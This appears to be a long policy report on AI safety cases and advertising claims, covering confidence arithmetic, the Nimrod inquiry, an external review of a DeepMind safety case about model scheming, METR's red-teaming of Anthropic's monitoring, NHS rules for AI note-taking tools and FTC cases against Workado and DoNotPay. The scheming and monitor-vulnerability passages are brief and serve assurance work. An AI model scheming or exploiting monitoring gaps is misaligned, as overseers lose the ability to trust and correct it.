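The evidence can be test results, comparisons with people or other systems, risk models, expert judgement, mathematical proofs, records from real use, or studies of a model's internal workings. Different kinds of evidence suit different parts of an argument. For example, a proof could show that the gate blocks every unmatched change, but RobotCorp would have to measure whether two tired reviewers notice a subtle fault.

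Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies, most of them on AI, and found that authors often claimed a system was "no worse" than a baseline without showing that the baseline was acceptable. Many also did not say how recent, independent or repeatable their evidence was. At most a tenth connected the claims to monitoring after release, which is a serious omission for products whose supplier can change the model at any time.

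### How doubt accumulates

A safety case can be logically sound and still leave a good deal of doubt, because small doubts about the parts add up. Suppose a claim needs three sub-claims to be true, and the company is 95 percent confident in each. In the worst case the three doubts never overlap, which gives the claim three separate ways to fail:

$$1-(0.05+0.05+0.05)=0.85$$

If the company has 95 percent confidence in each of the three sub-claims, it can guarantee only 85 percent confidence that all three are true. If the sub-claims are independent, some of the doubts overlap and the figure is slightly higher, at 0.95<sup>3</sup>, or about 86 percent. It stays at 95 percent only if the three are always either all true or all false.

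Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied both methods to a small fragment of a case about cyberattacks. The fragment had seven components, counting the warrants, and each needed 99.3 percent confidence to give 95 percent confidence in the fragment. Confidence of 95 percent in each component would have guaranteed 65 percent for the fragment, and a full case has many more components.

Separate arguments for the same claim can raise confidence in it. If either of two arguments would be enough alone, and the company is 90 percent confident in each, it can be 99 percent confident in the claim, provided the doubts are independent. If the doubt about both arguments comes entirely from one shared assumption, the second argument adds nothing and confidence stays at 90 percent.

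Confidence in a claim also differs from the rate stated in it. Suppose RobotCorp is 95 percent confident that its risk is 1 in 10,000, but thinks the risk is 1 in 100 if that claim is wrong. Its overall estimate should then be about 1 in 1,700, and most of that comes from the possibility that the safety case is mistaken. When a claim states a very low rate, the quality of the argument can affect the overall estimate more than the stated rate does.

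*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA study, reports little evidence that any proposed method for calculating such percentages would give trustworthy results in practice. According to the study, proponents usually present an example with a plausible answer and do not test the method. Barrett, Fox and colleagues obtained some of their probabilities by having language models play a panel of experts, which may make the numbers easier to reproduce but does not make them right. The arithmetic is still useful for finding out which doubts matter most and for showing that 95 percent confidence in each part does not mean 95 percent confidence in the whole.

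### Paper safety

On 2 September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, recalls that the safety case left 40 percent of the risks open or poorly mitigated, including the fatal one. The engineers who maintained the aircraft had no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed.

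The inquiry's report blamed a "widespread assumption by those involved that the Nimrod was 'safe anyway'" after 30 years of flying, according to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, and Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety".

Assuming the answer in advance is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Nancy Leveson, probably the best-known critic of safety cases, thinks the method encourages this bias, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). People whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that it is. Hobbs cites research suggesting that a safety case free of the bias may be impossible to write.

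Other engineers think the criticism is overdone. On a mailing list for safety specialists, Ladkin (2014) asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft do not suffer from the same bias. The question is fair, but safety cases would need protection from the bias even if other approval methods shared it. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept confirmation bias as a credible objection, but they reject some other objections as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers always write the case after development ends.

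Feakins, Habli and their colleagues complain that AI developers tend to write their safety arguments after training a model, and base them on the model not doing anything dangerous in tests. Aircraft makers also test their planes, but they base their safety arguments mainly on design decisions made over years of development. An AI developer could likewise include decisions about training data and methods in its safety case, and explain how it will handle problems after release.

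Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable". His report recommended having the equipment's operators help write them and renaming them "risk cases" to stop people from assuming safety. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence later considered and rejected risk cases.

### Searching for defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) is an attempt to make challenging a safety case part of the method for building one. The team making the case first makes the positive argument. They then look for defeaters and may write a counter-case, a structured argument that the system is not safe. They record any doubts they cannot remove, and someone has to assess and accept the remaining risk.

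In the RobotCorp trial, this search changed the argument. The first version borrowed an assumption from Google DeepMind that oversight good enough for human staff would also be good enough for an AI system. The team found no measurement that could confirm or refute this, so they replaced it with a target for the share of planted faults that the checks must catch. They also narrowed the agent's planned use from the whole company to product development.

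*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one proposed measure of progress, the share of defeaters that have been resolved. The Nimrod safety case shows the problem with relying on this measure. It had dealt with 60 percent of the risks and so would have looked more than half finished, but the risk that destroyed the aircraft was among the remaining 40 percent.

Safety case authors also have trouble seeing their own blind spots, so an outside review may do more good than a longer checklist. Barrett, Fox and colleagues mention a missile defence system in which outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved attributed this partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

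*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes such a review of the Google DeepMind case. Six people spent a day a week on it for three months. They followed Leveson's suggestion and tried to show that the system was unsafe. They found that Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or made clear whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to its own staff or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

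The reviewers also disputed a premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. They cited a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. CrowdStrike is a good example because the estimated losses were at least $2 billion in the UK alone, but Knight Capital's loss falls short of the $1 billion threshold the reviewers had adopted.

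The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on a deployment or had published it purely as research. If it was research, some of the missing material is easier to excuse. They also praised the company for publishing its tests and listing several defeaters of its own, which they needed for their review.

This is decent evidence that outsiders find faults that authors leave in. It is weaker evidence for Assurance 2.0 in particular, because Bloomfield helped create the method and is an author of both the review and the RobotCorp study, and neither compares Assurance 2.0 with another method.

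### Evaluators inside the companies

Those reviewers worked mostly from published documents. In late 2026 two AI companies offered outsiders much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes access similar to an employee's for six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announces agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

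METR's earlier work suggests how such access helps. When METR reviewed one Anthropic risk report, Anthropic shared five passages missing from the public version and a draft of its own internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). In another exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability is a potential defeater for any argument that relies on the monitoring, and an outsider with only the published report would have had little chance of finding it.

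Embedded evaluators can also see how a company makes decisions. OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but testing a model reveals little about whether staff follow the company's procedures. The reviewers of the Google DeepMind case thought that product tests could never be enough for a high-risk deployment without evidence about the organisation behind the product.

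The new arrangements are still a limited check on a safety case. The companies choose the evaluators and agree the scope with them, so the weakest part of an argument could fall outside it. A delayed report may arrive after the release it should have informed. Redactions are a smaller problem if the evaluator states whether they matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four AI companies, states that, except where noted, nothing redacted was important to its conclusions. It would help if evaluators made such a statement a condition of working inside a company.

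The arrangements also concern the model providers. A review of how Anthropic or OpenAI handles severe risks would not cover RobotCorp's robots, or whether a chatbot built on one of their models is suitable for children.

### What a sound case allows a company to advertise

If RobotCorp finished the work, the evidence met every target, and outside reviewers found no serious defeater, the company could tell customers that this version of the agent is acceptably safe for writing robot software, with these checks in place, for these three months. It could not just call the agent "safe", because the argument does not cover other uses, other versions or a company without the checks. Haddon-Cave prefers "the risks are controlled", which does not suggest that there are none.

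Those conditions belong in the headline claim. The claim would also expire early if Google DeepMind replaced the model in the second month and RobotCorp did not repeat its checks.

"Acceptably" also needs explaining, since RobotCorp chose the limit itself. If 2,500 companies each ran a coding agent with a risk of unacceptable harm of exactly 1 in 10,000 every three months, together they could expect about one case a year. Customers whose employees work next to the robots might accept that risk, but they would need to know the figure.

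As the draft stands, RobotCorp cannot make even the limited claim. It could truthfully announce that its coding agent "has a safety case", but customers would reasonably take this to mean that the case shows the agent is safe, and the company has no evidence for that.

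## AI note-taking tools in the National Health Service: safety cases required by rule

RobotCorp could choose whether to write a safety case, but a company that sells health software to the National Health Service (NHS) in England is supposed to write one, and so is the hospital or practice that uses the software. The maker's duty comes from the standard DCB0129, and the deploying organisation's from a companion standard, DCB0160. Since 2025, NHS England, which oversees the service, has been telling hospitals and GP practices to apply both standards to AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the notes.

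### What the two standards ask for

The standards date from 2009 and the current versions from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Both require a hazard log, which lists the ways the product could harm a patient, with the causes, effects, controls and risk rating for each. The argument in the safety case is based on the log and other evidence. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* describes this argument as usually risk-based, so meeting a technical specification would not be enough and the argument has to show that someone has understood and dealt with the relevant risks.

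Each organisation also appoints a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician who knows risk management. In a hospital, the officer sets out the hazards, the controls and the remaining risk, and the executive team decides whether to accept that risk, according to *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration*, a 2026 report by HSSIB, England's health safety investigators. Some of the people HSSIB interviewed were still unclear about where the officer's job ended and the executive team's began.

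Guidance issued with the standards includes an example scheme for rating risk. It has five levels of severity, from "minor" to "catastrophic", and five of likelihood, from "very low" to "very high". A grid converts each combination into a score from 1 to 5. A single death counts as "major", and a major hazard scores 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 at the five likelihood levels, from lowest to highest. A score of 3 is acceptable only if reducing the risk further is impractical. A score of 2 is acceptable if the cost of further reduction outweighs the benefit. The guidance describes the likelihood levels in words, such as "negligible or nearly negligible", without giving numbers.

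If the product changes, both the maker and the deployer have to go through the analysis again.

The work falls to two organisations because the maker cannot foresee every local set-up. HSSIB describes how Felicity, a four-year-old, received ten times the intended dose of a blood thinner on five occasions over one weekend. The hospital had adapted a prescribing system configured for adults for use with children, without a clear and consistent understanding of the hazards this introduced, and a safety case for the original product could not have covered that change.

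By law, NHS bodies need only "have regard to" the current versions of the standards, although the NHS's standard contract also requires them. Parliament has since changed the law so that future versions can carry a duty to comply, and since February 2026 that duty can extend to IT suppliers. HSSIB reports that the current notices lapse after July 2027.

### From a warning to a register

NHS England published its first guidance on note-taking tools on 27 April 2025. Less than two months later, its national chief clinical information officer warned that non-compliant tools were "still being widely used in clinical practice", in a letter quoted in Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals*. SSLMCs, which represents GPs, reported that practices were told not to use non-compliant tools and to finish their own DCB0160 risk assessment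 before deployment. It also reported that any tool that summarised consultations needed at least Class I medical device status, the lowest class. The letter put liability for non-compliant tools on the local trust, practice or individual clinician, according to an extract published by Patient Safety Learning (2025).

In January 2026 NHS England promoted the tools and published a register of suppliers (Hassey and Gooch, 2026, *The Silent Consultation, Where’s Wally? & Nobody's Story*). By March the register listed 19 companies (HTN, 2026). The suppliers certify themselves. NHS England states in its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* that it does not endorse any of them and carries out only "preliminary completion checks". Those checks presumably confirm that the documents are there without testing whether the argument in them holds.

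The device requirement then stopped applying to many products. On 29 July 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*. Under this guidance, a tool that only transcribes or summarises a conversation for a clinician to review is not a medical device, while one that suggests diagnoses is. Version 3 of NHS England's guidance lists alignment with the MHRA among its updates, but one passage still describes summarising by generative AI as something that "likely would qualify as a medical device".

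Whether software counts as a medical device depends on what its maker claims as well as what it does. In one of the MHRA's examples, a plain summarising tool becomes a medical device because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". A disclaimer elsewhere does not undo such a claim. A supplier that exaggerates can therefore become subject to stricter rules, which is a stronger deterrent than most advertising law offers.

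In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), the industry group techUK welcomed the clarity. The Royal College of Physicians objected that a summary involves judgements about what is important enough to include, so a tool that writes one can influence treatment without suggesting any. The college also expects responsibility for errors to fall more heavily on clinicians and trusts.

DCB0129 and DCB0160 apply whether or not a product is a medical device. They are now the main remaining safety rules for tools that only summarise.

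### One hazard, from cause to remaining risk

Suppose a patient tells a GP that penicillin once made her throat swell, and the draft note leaves this out. An invented hazard log entry might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Maker (DCB0129) | GP practice (DCB0160) |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The software mishears the drug, or drops the remark as background | Noisy room, badly placed microphone, or a custom template with no allergy heading |
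| Effect | The draft omits the allergy | A later prescriber sees no allergy and gives penicillin |
| Controls | A fixed allergy field that the software must fill or mark "not discussed"; a second check of the note against the transcript | Staff enter allergies directly in the patient's record; the GP reviews every draft; the practice locks the template |
| Evidence | Tests on consultations that mention an allergy | Audits of real notes; incident reports |

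The hazard's "major" severity rating is easy to justify. HSSIB describes prescribing systems in which staff had recorded penicillin allergies as allergies to penicillamine, a different drug listed next to penicillin in alphabetical menus. Some of those patients then received penicillin-type antibiotics and had life-threatening reactions, and at least one died.

Likelihood is harder to estimate. Suppose a group of practices uses the tool for 100,000 consultations a year, and patients mention a drug allergy in 5,000 of them. The tool omits 100 of these allergies, and the GPs notice 70 of the omissions. Of the other 30 patients, 27 already have the allergy on their record from an earlier visit. That leaves three patients a year with an allergy missing from their record, and most of them will not be prescribed the drug soon.

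The practices could reasonably call that "very low". But if 500 such groups use the product, 1,500 patients a year will have an allergy missing from their records, and the maker would have trouble calling that negligible. The example scheme does not specify whether likelihood is measured per consultation, per practice or per year across the country.

The scoring also gives a team that wants to launch an incentive to rate likelihood optimistically. If the team first rates the hazard's likelihood "medium", the hazard scores 3. Controls that reduce the likelihood to "low" leave the score at 3, and only "very low" reduces it to 2. The scheme doesn't require the team to put a number on the likelihood before choosing "very low".

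However, if the maker ran about 300 test consultations that mention an allergy and the note recorded it every time, the rule of three would support an omission rate below 1 in 100. The tests should include different accents and background noise, both of which NHS England's guidance warns about. Auditing real notes would take more work. If one consultation in 20 mentions an allergy, someone would have to go through about 6,000 to find 300. Searching the transcripts for the word "allergy" would be quicker, but would miss cases where the software transcribed the patient's words incorrectly.

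The share of omissions that GPs notice matters just as much. If they noticed 30 of the 100 instead of 70, seven patients instead of three would be left without a recorded allergy. A practice could measure this share in a training exercise by removing the allergy from 50 draft notes of simulated consultations. If the GPs noticed 35 of the 50 omissions, the true share would probably lie between 56 and 81 percent. That range is wide, but it is much better than assuming without testing that review works.

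Safehand, a consultancy that runs courses on the standards, finds that people interpret the columns "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls" in NHS England's log template differently. If one company rates the initial risk before any controls and another rates it after counting those already in the product, a buyer can't compare the two ratings.

### What a buyer gets beyond the advertisement

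Under the English rules, any health organisation considering a product "can request, and should be provided with" the maker's safety documents, according to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*. US advertising law also requires a company to have evidence for its claims, but the company can usually keep it private until a regulator asks. In those safety documents, a buyer can look up the allergy hazard and see whether the maker thought of it, what it built and what it tested. The buyer could not learn this from a low hallucination rate like the one Pieces Technologies advertised, since such rates normally don't count omissions.

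Buyers can also see from the log which controls the maker has left to them. If the maker's argument relies on GPs checking every allergy, a practice can decide before it signs whether its GPs have time for this.

This works only if hospitals receive the documents. Hospital staff told HSSIB that some makers of prescribing software would not share theirs before the contract was signed, citing confidentiality or intellectual property. After an upgrade, hospitals sometimes received a list of the changes but no updated safety case. HSSIB studied only prescribing systems, but it expects that its findings may apply to other digital products. Missing safety case updates would be a bigger problem with a note-taking tool that changes every few weeks.

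People can also easily mistake a place on an official list for approval. HSSIB found that people assumed a product on an NHS purchasing framework was good or safe, although the suppliers had assessed themselves and the framework's operator did not check their answers. A note-taking company on NHS England's register can truthfully advertise its place there, but many customers will probably infer that somebody has examined the product.

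### Relying on clinicians to catch the errors

Almost every safety argument for these tools depends on a clinician reading the draft. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from NHS England and the MHRA, states that users "remain responsible for reviewing, validating and approving" what the tool produces before anyone relies on it for care. Review is also part of why the simpler tools are not regulated as medical devices. All five of the MHRA's examples of tools that are not devices present the output to a clinician for review, while a tool that files its transcripts and orders tests without review counts as a device.

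Omissions are hard for a reviewing GP to catch. An invented diagnosis is visible on the page, but a note with a missing allergy looks complete, so the GP has to remember that the allergy was mentioned. Trainee doctors at NYU Langone edited AI-generated summaries less than human ones, which is a reason to doubt that reviewers will be thorough. Careful checking would also use up some of the time the tool is bought to save. The evaluation behind NHS England's promotion covered more than 17,000 patient encounters and found savings of two to three minutes per consultation, according to Hassey and Gooch.

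Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that Healthwatch England, the official body that speaks for patients, found wrong drug names and diagnoses. This finding shows that errors reach patient records, but not how often. According to the article, 27 tools are in use, and none is regulated as a medical device.

Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026) reports that Tim Cooper, a GP and the clinical safety officer of the note-taking company Heidi, thinks the missing safeguard is training clinicians to read the output critically. Training probably helps, and it is among the joint letter's requests, but the customer has to pay for it and keep it up. The MHRA tells device makers to reduce risks by design first, then by other protective measures, and to treat warnings as the weakest option. For the allergy, that means building the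 fixed field before asking GPs to be more careful.

### How many products have a safety case

NHS organisations often have no safety case for the digital products they use. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, researchers sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS trusts and regional health boards in February and March 2025. They asked how many digital products each used and which had the two safety case reports. The 178 organisations that gave usable answers reported 14,747 deployments. More than 10,000 of these, or 70 percent, had no documented safety assurance, according to Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*. Another 17 percent had both reports, according to Healthcare in Europe's account of the researchers' follow-up paper, so about 13 percent therefore had just one.

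Some of the missing files may exist, but a safety case that the hospital can't find does little to control risk. The figures cover all kinds of software and predate the first guidance on note-taking tools, so they can't show whether compliance is better for those tools. They also leave out GP practices. EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps In NHS* notes that compliance in primary care remains unknown.

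Organisations that don't follow the standards have had little reason to fear being caught. HSSIB found that NHS England received no information on whether trusts complied and took no action if they didn't. Some staff at NHS England thought enforcement was a job for the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals. The commission told HSSIB that it did not enforce the standards. It might confirm that a safety case exists, but would be unlikely to assess one because of the technical skill required.

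Incident reports are a weak substitute. A hospital pharmacist reported the confusion between penicillin and penicillamine in 2019, but the national alert came only in 2025. HSSIB has opened an investigation into note-taking tools in hospitals and expects to report in summer 2027. Its *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* warns that the routes for reporting AI-related incidents may be too immature to reveal new risks.

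Small organisations also lack help with the paperwork. NHS England tells them to complete a hazard log and safety case for a note-taking tool, but its *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* still lists example hazard logs among the material planned for 2026 and 2027.

### When the model belongs to someone else

Many note-taking companies build their tools on another company's model. Under DCB0129, the company that sells the tool is responsible for the whole product, including a model it did not train. If the model provider replaces that model, the company needs to repeat its 300 allergy tests.

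The joint letter tells NHS boards to secure contractual rights to monitor performance and manage changes, "including at AI model update milestones". Those rights bind the note-taking company, but they are of little use unless the company has a matching agreement with its model provider that gives it at least advance notice of updates and enough time to rerun the tests. Rerunning them should take little effort if the test set is automated.

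NHS England's review of the standards may address this. In 2025, its focus groups identified AI governance as a serious gap and judged that compliance was not adequately enforced by current means. A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026. The new powers over IT suppliers could support stricter duties, but NHS England has not yet decided what the revised standards will require of a company that supplies only the model.

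## Workado and DoNotPay: claims resting on another developer's tests or on none

US advertising law, like the English rules for note-taking tools, holds a company responsible for its claims about its product, even if someone else built the model. The FTC applied this principle in cases against Workado, which advertised an accuracy figure from its model's developers, and DoNotPay, which compared its chatbot to a lawyer without testing it against one.

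### The 98.3 percent detector

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a program to detect whether a person or a language model had written a text. The program coloured parts of a customer's text red, orange or green depending on how "robotic" each sentence read. Unlimited use cost $49 a month. According to the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company claimed on its website that the detector was 98.3 percent accurate on text from sources such as ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and that it had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

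Workado did not build or adjust the model behind the detector. Students in Norway made it for an undergraduate thesis on spotting machine-written academic text and released it publicly online. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The training data included no blog posts or Wikipedia entries, and no text from Claude, Bard or GPT-4.

The students' testing seems to have been sound. They used texts that the model had not seen in training, tried academic and non-academic writing, and published both sets of results. Workado took its 98.3 percent from the academic results. On non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5 percent, which means the error rate was 15 times as high.

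Workado had the least excuse on the cost of evidence, one of the six factors the FTC weighs in deciding what counts as a reasonable basis. It could have collected 500 marketing texts that people wrote before ChatGPT existed and generated another 500 with the four programs it named. Testing the detector on those 1,000 texts would have measured its accuracy to within about three percentage points, and the work would probably have taken a week or two.

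### Accuracy and detection rate

The complaint also gives a low detection rate, 53.2 percent, which is easy to confuse with the 74.5 percent accuracy. The detection rate is the share of AI-written texts that the detector labels as AI-written, while accuracy is the share of all texts, human and AI-written, that it labels correctly.

An example with 2,000 texts shows how both figures can be true of one detector:

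| | Labelled AI | Labelled human | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 AI-written texts | 532 | 468 | 53.2% |
| 1,000 human-written texts | 42 | 958 | 95.8% |
| All 2,000 texts | 574 | 1,426 | 74.5% |

The second row is a reconstruction that assumes half the test texts were AI-written and both figures come from the same test. The second assumption is uncertain because the complaint describes 74.5 percent only as the "best result". On those assumptions, the detector rarely misclassified human-written texts but missed almost half of the AI-written ones.

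Accuracy also depends on what share of the texts is AI-written. If 90 percent were human-written, the same detector would be 91.5 percent accurate, and if 90 percent were AI-written, it would be 57.5 percent accurate. Many of Workado's customers were marketers who wanted to know whether their AI-written copy would pass as human, so the accuracy they got was probably closer to the lower figure. If an editor screened 1,000 submissions of which 50 were AI-written, the detector would flag about 27 of those and about 40 of the human-written ones, so most of the flagged articles would be human-written.

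The complaint and the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) both distinguish the two measures. But the FTC's April 2025 press release announcing the case gave the "accuracy rate on general-purpose content" as 53 percent, and Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims* repeated this. Mufarrige, who heads the FTC's consumer protection bureau, also merged the two numbers in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (2026). He attributed them to "internal testing", although the students had done the tests and published them.

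The FTC's repeated comparison with a coin toss has the same weakness. A coin would also flag half of all human writing, whereas the detector in the example flags about 4 percent. The complaint is more precise, applying the comparison only to AI-written text. Workado's claim still fails, because 74.5 percent is far below 98.3 percent.

### What a detector has to do with chatbots

Workado's model is a classifier, which sorts each input into one of a fixed set of categories. It is much easier to test than a chatbot because each text has one right label and there are no replies to judge as harmful or merely unhelpful. Even so, its published accuracy did not hold for a different kind of text.

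A chatbot has the same problem with unfamiliar inputs. Its replies also vary randomly, and it has added layers that the model provider never tested. There is no reason to expect a provider's safety score to carry over more reliably than the students' accuracy score did. However, the size of the drop in the students' score is a poor guide to how much a chatbot's score would change. Large language models learn from far more varied text than a detector trained only on abstracts, so a change of subject probably hurts them less.

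### What Workado has to do now

Workado settled with the FTC, and the order in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* became final in August 2025. The order requires no payment. It bars the company from making claims about how well its products detect AI-generated content unless it has competent and reliable evidence for them. Workado must have that evidence whenever it makes or repeats a claim, and the evidence must be timely as well as good enough, so a test of last year's detector might not support an advertisement that runs this year.

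The order also lists the records that Workado must keep for any evidence it relies on. They include:

- the test data, where it came from, and how much of it falls into each category
- the steps taken to keep training texts out of the test
- the reasons why the test data suits the product's expected uses
- the statistical analysis, including "confusion matrices", which are tables of right and wrong labels like the one above

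With these records, Workado would almost certainly have noticed the problem. To complete the third item, someone would have had to explain why research abstracts were a suitable test for marketing copy.

Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing as well. The FTC refused, saying the ban on unsupported claims already covered the problem. Its analysis of the proposed order describes a requirement that Workado post a summary of the evidence on its website, but the final order does not include it, so customers may never see the evidence.

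### The robot lawyer

DoNotPay charged $36 every two months for a subscription to a service it called "the world's first robot lawyer". It told customers they could "sue anyone" at the press of a button and that its letters demanding payment would be "ironclad". Its website quoted the *Los Angeles Times* as calling the robot's work "astonishingly similar" to that of human lawyers. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, the quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site the newspaper runs for young people.

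DoNotPay was partly a wrapper company, since its service used OpenAI's ChatGPT along with other chatbot software. The FTC alleged that the company never tested whether the service's legal features worked like a human lawyer, and that its staff had not checked the quality of most of the documents and advice it produced. The company employed no lawyers and hired none to do the checking.

The complaint describes what happened when an assault victim tried to sue. The chatbot asked for a "short phrase" describing the incident. It then invited further questions, but answered anything the customer typed with a stock message about changing their profile settings. The resulting half-page letter contained the phrase, a demand for money and a warning about the cost of losing in court. DoNotPay also promised that another feature would check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations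 using only the owner's email address. The FTC said the feature could not do this.

DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC approved the final order by five votes to none in January 2025. The company had to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order in the FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* also bars it from claiming that a product works like a human lawyer, or performs any professional service like a professional, unless it has competent and reliable evidence. The order defines professional services to include accounting, medicine and translation.

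DoNotPay had already replaced the slogan "World's First Robot Lawyer" on its website with "Your AI Consumer Champion" in June 2023, according to the ABA Journal, the American Bar Association's magazine. "Champion" is probably vague enough to count as puffery, whereas "Lawyer" compares the product with a profession whose work other people can examine.

### A study that could have supported the claim

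"Robot lawyer" is a comparative claim, so the evidence has to include lawyers. A study could have gone roughly like this:

1. **Choose the tasks from the advertising.** DoNotPay promoted letters about broken contracts and defamation, small-claims filings, and appeals against parking tickets, among many others.
2. **Recruit ordinary people as clients.** Each one gets a file describing a dispute and explains it in their own words. A lawyer typing in the same dispute would supply facts that most customers would leave out, and would hide the service's failure to ask for them.
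3. **Include traps.** In some disputes the deadline for suing has passed, the sum is too large for small-claims court, or the client has picked the wrong court. DoNotPay had claimed that its service would help customers avoid complications of this kind.
4. **Send every dispute to both sides.** The service handles it once, and a lawyer who does this kind of work handles it separately with a different client who has the same file.
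5. **Have other lawyers grade the results blind.** Someone first puts all the documents into the same format. The graders decide whether each is fit to use, and record serious mistakes separately.

The company also has to decide in advance what "like a lawyer" means in numbers. A small study often finds no statistically significant difference even when the difference is large, so that result isn't enough to support the claim. If lawyers produced usable documents 90 percent of the time and the service 70 percent, a study with 20 disputes would probably miss that difference.

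A better approach is a non-inferiority test, which has to rule out the possibility that the product is worse by more than a chosen margin $d$. If both sides really produce usable documents at the same rate $p$, and the company wants an 80 percent chance of passing at 95 percent confidence, each side needs about this many documents:

$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 95 and 80 percent. With $p$ at 90 percent and a margin of five percentage points, $n$ is about 445. A margin of ten points reduces $n$ to about 111, but the company could then call its product as good as a lawyer even if it failed nearly twice as often. Using the same disputes on both sides may reduce $n$ somewhat.

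At two hours per dispute, 445 disputes would take lawyers about 890 hours before any grading. That is expensive but feasible for a single kind of document. But DoNotPay claimed to cover "two hundred areas of the law". Testing each area separately would take about 89,000 disputes, while a pooled test could miss an area in which the service was useless. Narrowing the claim would have been the cheapest way to solve this problem.

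Even a successful study would not rule out rare but serious mistakes. By the rule of three, finding none in 445 documents is compatible with a rate of up to one in 148. The study would also cover only documents, so it would not show that the service could argue in court, which some customers may expect from anything called a lawyer.

Some products have since scored higher than lawyers, as in the Vals AI test of legal research. A company like DoNotPay could not use that result to support claims about its own product, because the test used prepared research questions. No matter how good the underlying model is, it can't write a proper legal claim from one short phrase.

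### When a company can borrow a provider's tests

Neither order requires a company to do its own testing. Both define acceptable evidence by its quality and by the qualifications of the people who produced it, so a company that builds its product on another developer's model can in principle rely on that developer's test results. Whether those results support the company's claim depends on how much the finished product differs from what the developer tested.

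The overall failure rate $R$ of a product is an average over the kinds of request it receives:

$$R = \sum_k w_k r_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of requests of kind $k$, and $r_k$ is how often the product fails on them. A provider's test result is the same sum with the provider's mix of requests, its own version of the model and its own definition of failure. It carries over reliably only if all of these match, which gives five conditions:

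| Condition | What goes wrong otherwise | Workado |
|---|---|---|
| Same model version | Any of the failure rates may have changed | Apparently met |
| Same task | Some requests are of a kind nobody tested | Not met: marketing copy instead of abstracts |
| Same users | The mix of requests is different | Not met: text from other AI programs, which some customers wanted to disguise |
| Same failure measured | The number answers a different question | Doubtful: overall accuracy concealed the missed AI text |
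| Added layers retested | Instructions, documents or interface may cause new failures | Not met: it relied only on the students' tests |

The third condition can matter a great deal on its own. Suppose a provider finds that its model gives wrong dosage advice in 0.2 percent of questions about adults and 3 percent of questions about children. If 5 percent of the provider's test questions concern children, the published failure rate is 0.34 percent. A company that builds an app for parents, where 90 percent of the questions concern children, should expect a failure rate of 2.72 percent, eight times the published one.

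The company could have worked that out without running any tests if the provider had published the two rates separately. Wrapper companies should ask for results by type of request and the number of tests behind each result. Workado's order goes further and requires Workado to "secure and preserve" the data underlying any evidence it relies on. A company under a similar order would need more from its provider than an overall score.

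It is harder for a company to avoid retesting the layers it adds to a provider's model. The company might run a sample of the provider's test requests through its finished product, but a small sample supports only a weak claim. Suppose the provider ran 3,000 requests without a failure and the company repeats 300 of them, also without a failure. The provider's tests support a failure rate below one in 1,000 for the bare model, but the company's tests support only a rate below one in 100 for the product. To advertise the lower rate, the company needs 3,000 failure-free results of its own or a good reason to think that its layers add no failures.

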